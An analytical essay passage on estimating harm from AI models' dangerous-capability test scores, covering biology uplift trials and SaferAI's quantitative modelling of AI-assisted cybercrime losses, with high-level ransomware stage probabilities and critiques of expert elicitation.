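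| True average rate | Chance of no attack in three years |
|---|---|
| One a year | 5% |
| One every 10 years | 74% |
| One every 100 years | 97% |
| 0.3% a year | 99.1% |

The last row uses the median forecast in the first survey by Parry and colleagues. They asked for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. If AI doubled that risk from 0.3% to 0.6% a year, the chance of three years without such an outbreak would fall only from 99.1% to 98.2%, so three such years would hardly help to show which rate is right. It would take about 500 years without an outbreak to rule out a rate of 0.6%.

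Three years may also be too long a period to count, because models began to outperform biology experts on tests only in early 2025. Counting from then to the end of 2026 gives less than two years, which raises the highest rate that fits the evidence to more than 1.5 attacks a year.

The calculation doesn't show how many people tried. If nobody did, the lack of attacks is no evidence about whether a model would have helped an attacker. If ten groups tried with AI and all failed, their true chance of success could still be as high as 26%. If 300 groups tried and all failed, it would be at most about 1%. Safeguards could also explain the lack of attacks, by stopping people before they got far.

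Failed and foiled plots involving germs or toxins could give earlier evidence than a count of catastrophes. Investigators would have to find out what the suspects asked a model, whether its answers were right, and whether the suspects could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The METR article argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for proof might have to delay a release or operate without adequate protection. Using the filters early also gives a company time to refine them so that they block fewer honest scientists.

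The possible harm is also large enough to justify acting on a small probability. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without it. The median forecast of the yearly chance of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If each such outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase would mean an average of 400 extra deaths a year. The forecast risk only about doubled, even though the completion rate was five times as high with AI, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill and because the forecast includes accidents.

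Trials with novices could also miss the people of most concern, because AI may help those with more training more. Hong and colleagues point out that trained users can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Trials with teams of experts would be more relevant to the Critical threshold. But experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

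The opposite case is that ratings based on written tests overstate the danger. Hong and colleagues say such tests leave out hands-on skill and practical feasibility, citing a 2025 review by Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI. The best evidence for this objection is Hong and colleagues' own trial, in which models that beat experts on written tests made no clear difference to how many novices finished. After the results came out, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

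Reflection AI rates Beam "Limited" because, like Meta, it compares its model with other open models. Yet Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of a newer version of the virology test, not far below Astra's score on the older full version. Reflection AI can't withdraw Beam once people have downloaded it, whereas OpenAI can tighten Astra's safeguards if a later trial finds a large effect. METR's argument that a company can release a model and wait for the next trial therefore applies only to releases like Astra's.

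I think the objection shows that a High rating doesn't establish that novices can now make biological weapons, but it is a much weaker argument against a High rating as a precaution. The only large laboratory trial used models more than a year older than Astra, and its results couldn't rule out a doubling even with those models. Until someone repeats the trial with current models, a company has good reason to keep its safeguards strong while admitting that there is little evidence of uplift.

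A company could make that position easier to test by announcing, before the next trial, which results would lead it to lower the rating and which would lead it to add safeguards. Otherwise it could dismiss any trial that finds no effect as too small, accept any trial that finds an effect as proof, and never lower the rating.

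## Estimating harm from test scores

Harm is easier to estimate from a model's test score for cybercrime than for mass-casualty biological attacks, which are too rare to count. Cyberattacks happen every day, and police, security firms and victims publish some figures about them. In 2025, SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published two attempts to turn a model's test score into an estimate of money lost to cybercrime. Both use experts' estimates for the steps between score and harm that nobody has measured.

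### What a solved exercise is worth to a criminal

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single step of an attack. In its scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, installs malicious software, moves through the network and steals data or money. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of developing and deploying working malware without AI at 25%. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts how that chance would change if the group had an AI model with a particular level of skill.

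The researchers measured skill with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. The benchmark records how long the fastest human team took on each challenge, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five challenges, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that challenge were the hardest the model could solve. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

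The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed sharply. For the hardest challenge, the three remaining members of one group estimated 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other both estimated 38%. On average, the first group therefore expected a model that solved it to raise the chance by about 47 percentage points, compared with 13 for the second group.

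The first group argued that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malware development is messier than a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a model. They disagreed about whether the test result carries over to real attacks, which the exercise was supposed to estimate. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more challenges of this kind won't resolve the disagreement, and recommend trials that measure how much a model helps people.

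Five people is a tiny sample. The members of each group also spent most of a two-hour workshop discussing their estimates, so their agreement is weak evidence that either group was right. Some participants said they felt pushed to raise their estimates with each new challenge because the challenges came in order of difficulty.

### Dividing an attack into stages

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The method has six steps:

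1. Choose a scenario, with a type of attacker, a type of target and a way in.
2. Divide the risk into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss from each success. Then divide the attack itself into stages.
3. Estimate each of these numbers for a world without useful AI, from past attacks and expert review.
4. Choose a test whose scores might show how much AI would change each number.
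5. Ask experts for the new numbers at several levels of test performance.
6. Combine the answers into a range of yearly losses.

The nine scenarios range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state stealing missile designs. SaferAI took the stages of each scenario from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as gaining administrator rights or moving to other machines. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

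The fifth step takes the most work. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, experts first estimate alone, then discuss their answers and estimate again. They give a best guess and a range for each number at five levels of AI ability, so a scenario with ten uncertain numbers needs 50 estimates from each person. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

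SaferAI combined the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. The spread of results over many thousands of runs shows how uncertain the total is.

### Ransomware without AI

SaferAI published its full working for the baseline ransomware scenario, where attackers don't use AI. In it, gangs of about ten people look for companies with 75 to 250 employees that haven't fixed a flaw in software exposed to the internet. They steal the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

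| Stage | Best estimate of success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Get in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Control the malware from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt files and disrupt recovery | 80% | 60–90% |

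Multiplying the nine best estimates gives a 6.4% chance of success. SaferAI assumed 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, and a loss of about $0.8 million per success:

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

That is about 128 successful attacks. Most of each loss is the $650,000 cost of recovery. The ransom adds an average of $165,000, because SaferAI assumed that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each.

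The next table changes one number at a time to the low or high end of SaferAI's range and leaves the rest at their best estimates.

| Number changed | Low and high values | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 to 40 | $10 million to $410 million |
| Attempts per gang | 75 to 500 | $38 million to $256 million |
| Loss per success | $0.35 million to $1.9 million | $45 million to $243 million |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% to 90% | $41 million to $184 million |

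The number of gangs affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 40. To reach its figure of 10, SaferAI started with about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with software that a larger group supplies. It assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 40% of the gangs target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remaining gangs get in through software flaws. Hacking tests could not have supplied any of these figures. Across all nine scenarios, however, SaferAI's own analysis found that the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the loss per attack contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

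### Adding the test scores

SaferAI's AI-assisted numbers for this scenario come from the simulated experts. The estimates cover the best AI of October 2025 and a future AI that could solve the hardest tasks in Cybench and in BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from companies' bug bounty programmes. The most likely yearly loss was about $103 million with the October 2025 AI and $196 million with the future one.

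These figures can't be compared with the $102 million for attacks without AI, which is the product of best estimates. The AI-assisted figures come from a simulation that uses whole ranges of possible values. In that simulation, the most likely chance of a successful attack with the AI of 2025 is 1.6%. Comparing this with the 6.4% for attacks without AI would lead to the absurd conclusion that AI makes criminals much worse at ransomware.

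Both AI-assisted figures are very uncertain. For the AI of 2025, 90% of the simulated losses fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200, while moving to the stronger AI changed the most likely loss by a factor of only 1.9. The ratio between the two figures is probably more reliable than either figure, because some of the same uncertainty affects both. If SaferAI has counted twice as many gangs as really exist, both figures are too high, but the ratio hardly changes.

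The human experts expected AI to increase losses far more than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as much. They disagreed most about quantities, such as how many gangs there would be, and their estimates of these spread further apart as the test tasks got harder. Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same estimate whatever the AI could do. The simulated experts agreed with one another more, but that may only be because one model playing five characters gives less varied answers than nine people do.

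In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 increased expected losses, most of all in the invoice fraud scenario. Losses fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools can mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. SaferAI thinks part of the fall comes from how the simulated experts gave their ranges. For quantities, its method calculates an average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. If the best guess is 10 successful attacks and the range is 0 to 60, the average is 16.7. If a simulated expert then narrows the range to between 5 and 15 without changing the best guess, the average drops to 10, and the estimated harm falls by 40%.

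### Guesses, errors and changing attackers

The method arguably assumes what it needs to prove, because a company wants to know whether a high score means more harm and SaferAI answers by asking people what they think. The link between scores and harm is especially weak where no suitable test exists. For example, SaferAI used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations because some Cybench challenges involve encryption, but it admits that neither of the two benchmarks it used is ideal for this.

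Errors also multiply across the stages. If experts set each of the nine chances 10% too low, their estimate of the overall chance is only 39% of the true value. If all nine chances were at the bottom of their ranges, an attack would succeed about 0.1% of the time, and if all were at the top, 43%. Errors in different directions partly cancel, though. If the errors at each stage were independent, the chance of success would vary by a factor of roughly 12, compared with 40 for the number of gangs. That factor of 12 is probably too low, because an expert who overrates criminals at one stage will probably overrate them at the others.

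Criminals and their victims also change what they do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that risk models built on past data quickly become obsolete because attackers constantly adapt. Two of SaferAI's choices push its estimates up. It left out any new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. It also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, with no safeguards.

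One estimate, by contrast, may already be too low. Even with the stronger AI, the top of the simulated experts' range was about 712 attempts per gang per year. In autumn 2026, the hacker who used Cairn agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in less than a month. Those attempts were simpler than a full ransomware attack, but SaferAI starts counting when a gang first tries to exploit a flaw, so the comparison is fairly close.

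### Assumptions that ratings leave unstated

The usual reply is that companies make the same guesses without writing them down. Stelling and colleagues, who also worked at SaferAI, argue that a company with no stated limit on acceptable risk still sets one through the safeguards it chooses. When OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough, it had to make assumptions, which outsiders can't check, about how many people would attack them, how often the attacks would succeed and how much damage would follow.

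This reply is a much stronger criticism of release decisions than of ratings. A company can rate a model Critical for finding and exploiting zero-days without estimating how many gangs exist, but it needs that estimate to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Written assumptions also let other people find mistakes. To check its figure of 200 attempts, SaferAI worked backwards from the number of successful attacks per criminal and got 350 attempts a year for each gang. That calculation assumed a success rate of about 10%, but SaferAI's own probabilities for the stages of an attack multiply to 6.4%, which would give about 550 attempts. The mistake may not matter much, because SaferAI relied more on an estimate of how much work a gang can do. Companies don't publish the calculations behind a High rating, so other people can't check them for similar mistakes.

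An estimate in dollars can also include harm that the ratings exclude. The ransomware losses come from about 128 attacks at $0.8 million each, all far smaller than the $1 billion incident in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. AI could double the total without causing an incident that counts as severe under the framework. The method is weaker for the rare disasters that the ratings are meant to prevent, because SaferAI asked experts to estimate average losses, and people find it hard to account for extreme events in an average.

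Readers may mistake the $102 million estimate for a measurement. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, and suggests using them to compare risks and choose which to tackle first. This advice seems right. If a company released a model because its estimated harm was $90 million and its limit was $100 million, it would be relying on a difference far smaller than the error in the estimate.

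### Records that could replace the guesses

Police seizures and leaks are among the few sources on how many gangs there are and how often they succeed. LockBit, a ransomware group that police disrupted in February 2024, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims over four years, or about 3.3 victims per affiliate each year. SaferAI's numbers imply about 13 successes per gang each year, which is nearly four times too high if each affiliate is a whole gang. But if each affiliate is one person, a gang of ten would have about 33 victims a year, and SaferAI's figure is less than half what it should be. SaferAI treats affiliates as gangs in one part of its calculation and as individuals in another. Better records could show which is right, although the gangs that police infiltrate may not be typical.

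AI companies' records of misuse could show how many customers attempt attacks, how many get past the safeguards and what they ask for. They would be most useful if they included failed attempts, which criminals have no reason to publicise. But these records would leave out gangs that run downloaded models themselves, and improved detection might make misuse appear to be growing.

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce underreporting by victims, who often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations. The reports would still cover only attacks that somebody noticed and that met the law's definition of an incident. A new law would probably also make attacks seem to rise in its first year, so researchers would need several years of reports under the same law to see a trend.

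Insurers' claims records could improve estimates of loss, which depend heavily on the source. SaferAI found that one security firm reported an average ransom payment of about $550,000 and another reported $2.73 million. Part of the difference may come from surveys that ask companies about their most serious attack, which raises the average. Insurers have to establish what an attack cost before they pay, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that insurers have pushed for cyber risk to be estimated in money. However, their records leave out uninsured companies and losses too small to claim. Insured companies may also have better security than uninsured ones, or be more willing to pay a ransom.

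Trials that measure speed and cost could be used directly to estimate the number of attempted attacks. SaferAI assumed that half of all attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten. From the average of 4.25 days, it estimated that a gang could manage about 150 attacks a year. If a trial found that AI halved the working time, that limit would rise to about 300. This estimate would be biased because the trial measures only the hacking, and a gang that breaks in twice as fast still has to negotiate with victims, launder the money and avoid arrest. Volunteers may also work differently from criminals, and researchers can't recruit a state's best hackers to attack a real weapons maker.

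SaferAI could test some of its results before anyone has counted the gangs. It estimated that AI would increase losses from invoice fraud more than losses from any of the other eight kinds of attack. Insurers or police could check this by recording losses from each kind of attack in the same way every year. Data that matched the estimate wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, but if losses from invoice fraud grew more slowly than the rest, SaferAI would have good reason to revisit its experts' answers.
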